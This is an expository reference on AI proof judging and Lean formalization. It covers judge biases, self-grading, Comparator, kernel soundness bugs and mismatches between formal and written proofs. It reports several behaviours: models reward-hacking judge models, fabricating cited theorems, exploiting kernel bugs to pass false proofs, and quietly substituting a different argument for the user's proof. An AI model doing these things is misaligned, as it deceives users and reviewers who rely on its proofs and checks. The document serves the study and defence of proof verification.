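Citations are even harder to check, because the judge may be unable to tell whether the cited result exists. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested a judge on 21 proofs of First Proof problems, ten of them invalid. When it read each proof as a whole, the judge caught eight of the ten. The two it missed presented false mathematical claims, unfamiliar to the model, in a form that looked rigorous. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's invented "Quoted Theorem" in metric geometry is an error of this type.

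Sun then required the judge to expand every step and support each outside result with a proof or a precise citation. The judge rejected all ten invalid proofs but also failed to verify three of the 11 valid ones. It did not verify one of these because the proof didn't state that a certain group consists of matrices, an assumption specialists would take for granted. With only ten invalid proofs, the true false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 31%.

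Polished presentation has a smaller measured effect. In *QEDBENCH*, proofs with more mathematical typesetting tended to get higher scores from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, but the correlations were only about 0.17 and 0.16. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such correlation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mentions biases toward longer answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own answers. It cites work from 2023 that compared judges with human preferences, which is weak evidence about how current models judge proofs.

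### Models grading their own proofs

A model acting as a judge might score its own proofs higher because it favors the kinds of arguments it uses, or because it makes the same mistakes when writing and grading. The grading of the 2026 USAMO by Dekoninck and colleagues seems at first to show such a bias. The table gives each judge's scores before the jury combined them.

| Author of the proofs | Score after human review | GPT-5.4 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
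|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

Gemini and Opus overrated their own proofs by 11.3 and 11.9 percentage points respectively, mostly because they were lenient graders in general. Gemini overrated Opus's proofs by more, 19.1 points, though weak proofs leave more room for inflation. Opus awarded about 22% of the points that its own proofs should have lost and 23% of those that Gemini's should have lost, so it was about equally lenient with both. Gemini awarded 44% of such points to its own proofs and 36% to Opus's, which could be a slight preference for its own work or chance.

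In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez and colleagues similarly found that judges changed the scores of models from their own family by only −0.014 to +0.033 on the 0-to-1 scale, after accounting for proof quality and each judge's overall strictness.

Dekoninck and colleagues used a standard format and the lowest-score rule to limit the effects of style and leniency, and they let the USAMO judges run code to check calculations. GPT-5.4 alone would have come as close to the human-reviewed scores as the jury did, but the team could not have known that in advance. Rubric quality also mattered more than the team had expected. Small wording problems often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human graders.

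### Whether checking is easier than proving

Following a proof should take less skill than finding one, but test scores for judging proofs and writing them aren't directly comparable. A judge that flips a coin is right about half the time, while a model that writes random proofs is almost never right.

*AdvancedMathBench* provides a better test by comparing 11 model configurations as authors and judges of proofs on the same 31 qualifying-exam problems. GPT-5.5 wrote valid proofs 62.1% of the time and GLM-5.2 36.0%. As a judge, however, GLM-5.2 had a balanced F1 of 68.1 with reasons included, compared with 58.0 for GPT-5.5. Across all 11, skill at proving had a rank correlation of 0.21 with this score and 0.78 with the rate of rejecting flawed proofs. Better provers tended to find more errors but also to reject more valid proofs.

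The best evidence that checking proofs is easier than writing them comes from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a small model that the benchmark's creators trained as a judge. It could prove only 27.0% of the undergraduate problems, compared with 64.5% for GPT-5.5. After training on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, it reached a balanced F1 of 79.1 on verdicts for 94 new proofs, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Requiring eight separate checks to agree raised its score to 82.1. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test based on theoretical computer science papers, also reports that its automated verifier was more than 90% accurate when measured against expert judgments, while the strongest system solved 71% of the test's tasks.

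A model that rarely makes a certain type of error can still miss it in someone else's proof. Structural errors, such as incomplete arguments and wrong references to earlier steps, accounted for only two of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, but as a judge, it missed 25 proofs with such errors.

Checking a proof is also no easier than writing one when the proof leaves out the hard part, as ProofCouncil's failed matroid proof did in June. A judge can report the missing step without knowing whether the statement is true, but to certify the proof, it would have to find a source for the step or prove it.

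### Judges as a source of training rewards

When a model grades proofs, its mistakes matter more if its verdicts serve as training rewards, because a flawed proof that it accepts earns the same reward as a valid one. The same happens when rewards depend only on the final answer and an unsound argument reaches the right one.

When a judge is used to train a model, the judge's random mistakes mostly slow training, but the model can learn to exploit consistent ones, which is called reward hacking. The judge may therefore accept flawed proofs from that model far more often than it accepts ordinary flawed proofs. *Checking the Checkers* reports that some judges become much more likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with irrelevant text, and that larger judges aren't reliably more resistant to this.

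A stricter judge can reject too many correct responses. One reward model in the same review accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Training with such a judge would discourage many good arguments, especially if it rejected unusual methods more often than familiar ones.

*AdvancedMathBench* reports this trade-off between rejecting flawed proofs and accepting valid ones in a judge trained for the paper. Rewarding the judge for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts raised the share of flawed proofs it rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%. Additional expert annotations raised that share to 79.8%, but most of the new examples were flawed proofs, and the share of valid proofs the judge accepted fell from 66.1% to 56.8%. Models then repaired flawed proofs using the experts' corrections. After the repaired proofs were added to the training data, the judge accepted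 81.4% of valid proofs and still rejected 77.0% of flawed ones.

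## How systems perform when the proof must pass a computer check

Every model used to judge proofs accepts some flawed ones. A formal proof doesn't need such a judge, but the model writing it has to include steps that a mathematician would leave to the reader.

### From a formal statement to an accepted proof

Work on a Lean proof starts with a formal statement, such as the one about x + 1/x at the start of this reference.

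Suppose a model plans to prove the lower bound from the identity x + 1/x − 2 = (x − 1)²/x. In its first attempt, it uses the command `ring`, which rearranges expressions by the general rules of algebra. Lean reports an error on that line and displays the equation it could not establish. The command ignores the assumption that x is positive, and the identity fails at x = 0. (Lean defines division by zero as zero, so the left side would be −2 and the right side 0.)

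The model then revises the proof. It states that x is not zero, clears the fractions with `field_simp`, and only then uses `ring`:

```lean
theorem min_of_sum :
    (∀ x : ℝ, 0 < x → 2 ≤ x + 1 / x) ∧
    (∃ x : ℝ, 0 < x ∧ x + 1 / x = 2) := by
  constructor
  · intro x hx
    have hne : x ≠ 0 := hx.ne'
    have h : x + 1 / x - 2 = (x - 1) ^ 2 / x := by
      field_simp
      ring
    have hsq : 0 ≤ (x - 1) ^ 2 / x :=
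      div_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) hx.le
    linarith
  · exact ⟨1, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

`hx` is the assumption that x is positive, and `hsq` is the fact that a square divided by a positive number is never negative. `linarith` derives the lower bound from `h` and `hsq`. The last line uses x = 1 to show that the sum can equal 2.

Commands such as `ring` and `linarith` search for proofs and may contain bugs. Lean therefore turns their output into a detailed proof in its own logic and passes it to the kernel, a small program that does the final check. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as having the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic. The kernel would normally reject a faulty proof from `ring`.

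Lean would reject every attempt to prove the general claim in the bluff, so the model could not submit the bluff as it could in a prose proof. It would have to find another argument or give up.

If a model fails a thousand times to prove a statement in Lean, the user is normally left with no proof rather than a false one. But a rejection doesn't show that the statement is false, or even that the model's idea was wrong, since the model may have been unable to express a sound argument in Lean.

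OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October. About 45% of them came with some Lean code, but the three that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. This is weak evidence, because three manuscripts chosen at random would all lack Lean code about 17% of the time.

### Placeholders, added axioms and altered statements

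A Lean file can compile without proving what it appears to prove. The simplest way is to write `sorry`, a placeholder that stands in for a missing proof. Lean issues a warning but lets the rest of the file use the result. Placeholders are useful in drafts, because a model can first check that its lemmas imply the theorem and then prove them one at a time. `sorry` relies on an axiom that, according to Lean's documentation, "can be used to prove anything".

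An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add one. A model could add the bluff as an axiom:

```lean
axiom equal_terms (f g : ℝ → ℝ) (a : ℝ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (h : f a = g a) :
    ∀ x : ℝ, 0 < x → f a + g a ≤ f x + g x
```

Under this axiom, if two functions are equal at some positive a, their sum is smallest there. The lower bound for x + 1/x follows. But x and the constant 1 are also equal at x = 1, so the axiom implies that x + 1 is at least 2 for every positive x, which is false at x = 1/2, where the sum is 1.5. The axiom therefore contradicts ordinary arithmetic, and Lean can prove any statement from a contradiction.

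The command `#print axioms` exposes both tricks by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including those its lemmas use. A finished proof should depend on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor's check marks are not enough, because they appear next to a theorem even when one of its lemmas contains a placeholder.

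A system can also change the statement. It might replace the 2 in the lower bound with a 1, or leave the text alone and redefine a symbol so that the statement becomes trivial. A tool called Comparator prevents this. Someone the user trusts first writes a challenge file that contains the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator then compiles the submission in an isolated environment and accepts it only if:

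- the statement, and every definition it depends on, matches the challenge file;
- the proof uses only permitted axioms;
- the kernel accepts a copy of the proof exported from that environment.

The Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Comparator cannot check whether the challenge file states the problem its author intended.

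The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it contained no placeholders but was invalid because it exploited a kernel bug. The developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) add that the bug could also defeat Comparator. In September, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) fixed three more such faults, which AI testing had found. These cases are rare and require deliberate exploitation or an unusual construction, but they are a reason to check important proofs with several independently written kernels.

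### Formal proofs of recent results

Contest problems are no longer a hard test for the best formal proof systems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam with proofs in Lean, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12.

ArXivLean, MathArena's formal benchmark, uses theorems from new research papers. For the September 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra turned results into Lean statements. A team member with Lean experience then compared the statements with the papers and kept only those whose proofs could reasonably be written in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models score near zero without this selection.

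Each system receives the problem in prose and in Lean, and may add any number of lemmas. It can run Lean and edit its files before submitting. Comparator then accepts or rejects the proof. The table compares the results on the 53 statements with the same systems' September scores on the two natural-language benchmarks.

| System | Formal proofs (ArXivLean) | 95% interval | Final answers (ArXivMath) | False statements (BrokenArXiv) |
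|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.2% | 34–61% | 82.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 39.6% | 27–53% | 87.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.8% | 23–49% | 91.5% | 82.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 7–27% | 64.2% | 63.5% |

GPT-6.1 Sol led on both natural-language tests but came third in Lean, where it proved 19 of the 53 statements and Opus 5.5 proved 25. That difference could be due to chance, but the evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 is much stronger. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 benefits from being better at coding, which is plausible because a Lean proof is a kind of program.

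Opus 5.5 has no comparable lead in prose proofs. At First Proof in October, the harness that used it did worse than GPT-6 Astra alone. A high score on formal proofs is therefore not a reliable sign that a system writes good prose proofs, or vice versa.

Two statements from the March edition show the range of difficulty. One concerns a continuous function F on the positive numbers that is not constant and has F(1) = 0. It also satisfies

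F(xy) + F(x/y) = P(F(x), F(y))

for some symmetric polynomial P of degree at most two. The task is to show that P(u, v) must equal 2u + 2v + cuv for some constant c.

Setting y = 1 gives 2F(x) = P(F(x), 0), so P(u, 0) = 2u for every value u that F takes. F is continuous and not constant, so it takes infinitely many values. Since P(u, 0) is at most quadratic in u, it could equal 2u at no more than two values of u unless the two were identical. Therefore P(u, 0) = 2u for all u, and the symmetry of P gives the rest.

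Five systems proved this in Lean, and all followed this outline. They differed in how they proved that F takes infinitely many values, a step that a prose proof might state in half a sentence. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 used the intermediate value theorem, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used the fact that the set of values is connected. GLM-5.1 and Harmonic's Aristotle showed that a finite set of values would contradict continuity.

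No system proved the other statement, that certain highly symmetric networks always contain a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Its proof takes up nearly all of a 17-page paper and uses recent results missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so a system would have had to prove those results first. But no system came close to a convincing sketch in prose either, so Dekoninck and colleagues blame the depth and length of the proof more than the difficulty of writing it in Lean.

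### Proofs in a minimal logic

A failed Lean proof may reflect bad reasoning, unfamiliarity with Mathlib or a mistake in the code. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* tries to isolate the reasoning. Its benchmark, ProofGrid, uses a proof language simple enough to explain in a short prompt and includes tasks that consist only of equations. The problems have no mathematical subject matter, so a model can't solve them by recalling a theorem.

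For example, suppose the premises are "A or B", "not A" and "B implies C". A proof of C can derive B from the first two premises and then C from B and the third. ProofGrid's 15 tasks ask models to:

- construct such proofs;
- check proofs that may contain an invalid step, such as inferring A from B and "A implies B";
- repair proofs by restoring hidden parts or filling in missing steps.

ProofGrid checks proofs with a program that is as strict as Lean about inferences but less strict about form. The program accepts small departures from the required notation, so a misplaced symbol doesn't count as a failure of logic, and it identifies the first substantive error.

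On one proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. On another, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini scored 6%, even though o4-mini had reportedly answered 99.5% of the questions on the 2025 AIME. These models are old, and the paper reports that newer ones do well on several of the basic tasks. But tasks with many interacting constraints or long chains of small steps were still far from solved, and no model could solve the hardest ones.

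Leading models often had a good proof strategy but made mistakes carrying it out. Feedback from Lean should help most with these mistakes, since it points to the faulty line and leaves the strategy to the model. Many models were also overconfident about their repairs to equation proofs, so their confidence was a poor substitute for the checker.

### Open problems posed by Erdős

The theorems in ArXivLean already have proofs, whereas the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős were open in August 2026. The benchmark accepts a Lean proof of either a conjecture or its negation. In the main test, each system made one attempt at each conjecture, with a 72-hour limit and the $300 budget. The systems had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

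GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by resolving two conjectures. Four systems resolved none: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Astra's other 66 attempts produced no proof that Comparator accepted within the budget. If the test had asked for proofs in prose, some of those attempts might have ended in false claims that only experts could have caught.

Adamczewski and Bloom later gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, outside the main test. Across all its attempts, it resolved five of the 68:

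| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405–$1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–$271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–$249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. Extra attempts evidently help with some problems, such as 548 and 571, but not with most. Another 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures resolved none of them.

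Problem 1 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. It concerns sets of n different whole numbers from 1 to N in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property, so N can be as small as half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had brought this down to about 22% of 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that N can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough. The proof doesn't establish how large n must be. Bloom later rewrote the argument using lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

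Others have since solved more. By October 29, 2026, Epoch AI had recorded solutions to 17 of the 68 problems, many of them from OpenAI's October release. This count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so it doesn't change the benchmark scores.

An earlier study covered more problems and was less selective. In *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (May 2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems in a public Lean collection. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the collection included variants and parts of problems. The nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent clearly resolved four of those problems. It resolved only a variant of the fifth and two of the three parts of the sixth. For the seventh, the result depended on which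 definition of "density" Erdős had meant.

The percentages are similar, 2.5% in May and 3% in September, but the September problems were much harder. Volunteers had formalized the 353 statements in the May set without regard to their importance, and many AI-solved Erdős problems have turned out to be obscure and easy to settle with known methods. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in the September set so that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal.

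### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line in the complex plane. This implies the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

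Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper. The code is about 17 million lines long. Mathlib has nearly two million lines, according to Lean's website. With no prose proof to referee, other people could check the result only by checking the code.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct within a day, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that its theorem matched Mathlib's. Several kernels then accepted the proof. Two of them have formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof, which guards against bugs like the one in July.

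The mathematician Michael Rubinstein used servers at the University of Waterloo to run his own checks of the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. An independent kernel also accepted the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results behind them. The main theorems include a version of the hypothesis generalized to a wider family of functions.

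Even compiling a project of this size can be difficult. In September, Anthropic released a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena describes a review done at Anthropic's request. The reviewer's own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Riemann proof soon became easier to handle, because on November 25 Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. Comparator took five hours to check it, and all six kernels it ran accepted the proof.

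The 3% on the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark is a success rate, but Alpöge worked with Claude on one chosen problem, so his success can't be used to estimate how often similar projects fail. Anthropic's Fermat project differed from Alpöge's because it put a known argument into Lean. Xena's *FLT* (2026) identifies the source as a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof.

A large project can also supply missing background mathematics, which a benchmark budget may not allow. Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib and adds no axioms, so it has to include proofs of every other result it needs. This is one reason such proofs can become very long.

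A success rate matters when a reader has to decide whether to believe a new proof without checking it, but it matters much less for the Riemann proof because the kernels checked it. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, but the guide's argument rests on 13 numbered hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

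## Whether a computer-checked proof says what the written proof says

A formal proof often comes with a paper that explains it in ordinary prose. Increasingly, models produce the formal version by autoformalization, the machine translation of mathematical text into a formal language. People needed about 20 work-years to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Anthropic's agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November they could do it in 30 hours.

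Anyone who wants to rely on such a pair of documents has to ask:

- whether Lean's acceptance of the proof can be trusted;
- whether the formal statement is the theorem that the paper announces;
- whether the argument in the paper is the one that Lean checked.

A translation of the lower bound for x + 1/x shows how a proof can pass Lean and still miss the theorem. Suppose the translator declares x to be a natural number instead of a real number:

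```lean
theorem min_of_sum_nat :
    ∀ x : ℕ, 0 < x → 2 ≤ x + 1 / x
```

Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1/x is 1 at x = 1 and 0 for every larger x. The sum x + 1/x is therefore 2 at x = 1 and x after that. The formal statement is true and easy to prove, but it doesn't cover x = 1/2 or any other fraction. Even at x = 2, the formal sum is 2, while the actual sum is 2.5.

### How far to trust Lean's acceptance

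Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, begins with Lean's logic. Lean is based on type theory, which avoids the paradoxes of early set theory by making them syntax errors. A 1997 paper by B. Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's. It also showed how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore imply one in the extended set theory, and few mathematicians expect to find one there.

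The software is a more likely source of trouble. The false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof relied on two unrelated bugs. The kernel skipped a check on one part of a definition. Nanoda made that check but accepted the faulty expression because of its own bug, which had already been fixed by the time the kernel bug was reported. The proof had passed a week-old version of nanoda.

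Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival system Isabelle, took this as evidence against independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed, and compared them to a spare car towed behind the first that also fails to start. De Moura drew the opposite conclusion, because the false proof needed two bugs to get through. His argument is convincing for accidental errors, since two separately written programs are unlikely to fail on the same proof by chance. It is weaker against an AI system that searches for bugs, which can look for one in each checker.

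*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes safeguards that Lean's developers have since added. A new command, `lake check`, rechecks a finished project in an isolated environment, and its strictest mode runs four additional kernels. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent if set theory is. Con-leche could still go wrong if the compiler that turns it into a running program has a bug. The developers therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would then probably pass both versions only if two unrelated compilers had matching bugs.

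Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in how Lean cut up strings of text. The bug made Lean 4.33.1 display check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the next version fixed it.

Even a perfect kernel would accept the natural-number version of the x + 1/x theorem, because its proof is valid.

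### Whether the formal statement is the intended theorem

Xena gives a misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem that a reader could easily miss. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Anyone who tried to prove the statement would quickly find this mistake. A mistranslation that weakens a theorem is more dangerous, because Lean can accept a proof of the weaker theorem.

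Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but other theorems depend on long chains of definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code that are not in Mathlib. In Axiom Math's formal classification of the finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. They include definitions of all the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. As of mid-November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

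He thought the best evidence that the definitions were correct was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem. The classification states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. That reasoning doesn't rule out a mistake that weakens the theorem, such as a definition of "simple" that covers too few groups.

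Comparator requires the statement to be in a separate file, which lets a mathematician compare it with the paper without reading the proof. Axiom Math's AxiomProver also puts the statement in its own file, as Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang explain in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026).

Few counts of such mismatches exist, although *LeanReviewBench* now provides a benchmark for reviewing whether Lean projects match their source mathematics. According to Xena, which gives the clearest figure, 290 of the results in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, but in about 38 of those (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem,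 so these are omissions more than mistranslations. Still, the share of results with Lean code overstates the share whose main theorem Lean has checked.

The original question in an open problem may also be unclear, as it was for the Erdős problem that depended on the meaning of "density". If the source doesn't define the term, comparing the formal statement with the source can't settle which meaning was intended.

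### When Lean checks a different argument

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the first, the AI is given a correct formal statement and a purported prose proof, and it succeeds if it produces any proof of that statement that Lean accepts. In the second, faithful translation, the AI must preserve the meaning of every definition, statement and argument in a text. Only faithful translation can show that the written argument is correct.

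They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as

(x − 1)(x + 1)²

and stated that both factors are nonnegative. Neither claim is true. At x = 0 the product is −1 but p(0) is 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. When Bastounis and colleagues asked for this argument in Lean, the model found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The theorem is true and Lean has checked it, but the user's proof is still wrong. The bluff about x + 1/x could get the same treatment if a model replaced it with the algebraic proof and kept quiet about the change.

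A model can also replace a correct argument with a different one. In one example, the claim is that if A is a symmetric matrix, the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative. The written proof changes coordinates so that A becomes diagonal, then adds up the squares of the diagonal entries. The model's Lean proof skips the change of coordinates and adds up the squares of all of A's entries. Both proofs are valid, and the Lean one is shorter.

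These substitutions follow from how such systems usually work. The model drafts a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. No step checks whether the draft still follows the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the Lean proof back into prose doesn't remove the problem. Someone still has to check that the new prose matches the Lean code and then compare that prose with the original argument.

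### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite somewhere. OpenAI's Lean repository for the proof, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contains two main theorems. The first is that in unbounded space there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts forever. The second is a similar result for flows that repeat in space. The two theorems correspond to two of the alternatives in the official statement of the Millennium Prize problem.

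OpenAI describes the code as a formalization of the results in its paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two, partly with GPT-6 Astra's help, and report two differences.

The first difference is in a lemma about functions on a torus, a surface on which each coordinate wraps around. The lemma solves an equation for an unknown function and bounds the solution's derivatives up to order m. The paper's bound uses derivatives of the given function up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean result needs order m + 5. Both proofs split the function into waves and show that a sum over all frequencies k converges. The terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³ in the paper and 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ in the Lean code, and both sums converge because any power above 2 is enough in two dimensions. Lean has checked a weaker bound than the paper's, but this isn't evidence that the paper's bound is false. The given function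 is smooth, so the extra derivative always exists.

The other difference is deeper. To show that two solutions must coincide, both proofs bound a term involving the difference between the solutions' pressures. The paper's bound depends on a single measure of how large the difference in velocity is near a given region. The Lean proof's bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and the known relation between the two measures can't be used to remove the extra term. To prove its bound, the paper cites a published theorem about the operator that recovers pressure from velocity, whereas the Lean proof uses an easier fact about the operator and an inequality that introduces the dependence on steepness.

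Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. The formal theorem would stand even if the paper's lemma were false, because Lean checked a complete argument for blow-up that uses its own versions of these estimates. But Lean's check does not support the paper's argument where the two differ. A mathematician who wanted to use the sharper bound elsewhere would have to check it by reading the proof.

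Press coverage sometimes confused the computer-checked proof with the written one. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's proof had been certified in Lean, "which all but guarantees its correctness". That is right about the theorem but overstates what the check shows about the paper's written proof. Quanta Magazine was more careful and wrote that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

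### Why no algorithm can translate every text faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is impossible to automate in full generality. In a simplified version of their example, a textbook gives an equation with whole-number coefficients that contains a number n and several unknowns. It defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, and sets r = 1/(N + 1). It then remarks that

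(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1

The identity is elementary if r exists, but r exists only if the equation has no solution for some n. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so r is undefined and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark.

A careless translation would still compile. Lean's function `sInf` returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, but it returns 0 for an empty set. If the translator defines N with `sInf`, N becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the command `ring` proves the identity. Lean then accepts a statement about a number that the textbook never defined.

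To avoid this, the translator must determine whether N exists. Even for a fixed n, no algorithm can always tell whether an equation of this kind has a solution in natural numbers, which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. Deciding whether N exists is harder, because the translator must determine whether the equation has no solution for some n. With nine or more unknowns, no algorithm can decide this in general, even with a machine that could always tell whether a program will stop. Other examples can be made harder still, without limit.

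### What the impossibility result means in practice

The theorem rules out a translator that gets every possible text right, but we can't tell from it how often difficult texts occur. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, yet programmers prove that particular programs do, and Lean normally requires such a proof before users can reason about a function. A human translator who came across the textbook's remark would ask the author to show that N exists. Mathematical papers usually include such arguments, because a proof that uses an object without showing it exists has a gap.

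A system could also ask for clarification when a sentence is ambiguous. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026), which discusses the Navier–Stokes case, treats such a sentence as having a set of possible translations and requires the system to state a policy for handling them. The theorem still applies, since some texts would remain untranslated, but a system that sometimes declines to translate can avoid many of the errors of one that always produces a translation.

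The theorem also does not explain the mismatches in OpenAI's proof. It was clear whether the lemma used m + 4 or m + 5 derivatives. The Lean proof took a different route, and comparing the two statements is enough to show this.

Results from 2026 suggest that the quality of the system matters more in practice. In May, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into some 500,000 lines of Lean, and Hales lists the project among the milestones of autoformalization. Lean experts quickly found serious faults. Meta reported that the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy looked through them and put the accurate share at 0%. Another reviewer found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems.

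The impossibility theorem also applied to the projects that followed, but they went much better. Quanta Magazine reports that experts concluded Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem had worked, and that independent experts were satisfied with Axiom Math's formalizations. These included a formalization of the Stacks Project, a huge textbook on algebraic geometry, the field in which Meta's system had struggled. An expert's general satisfaction is weaker evidence than a count of errors, especially for projects too large for anyone to read in full.

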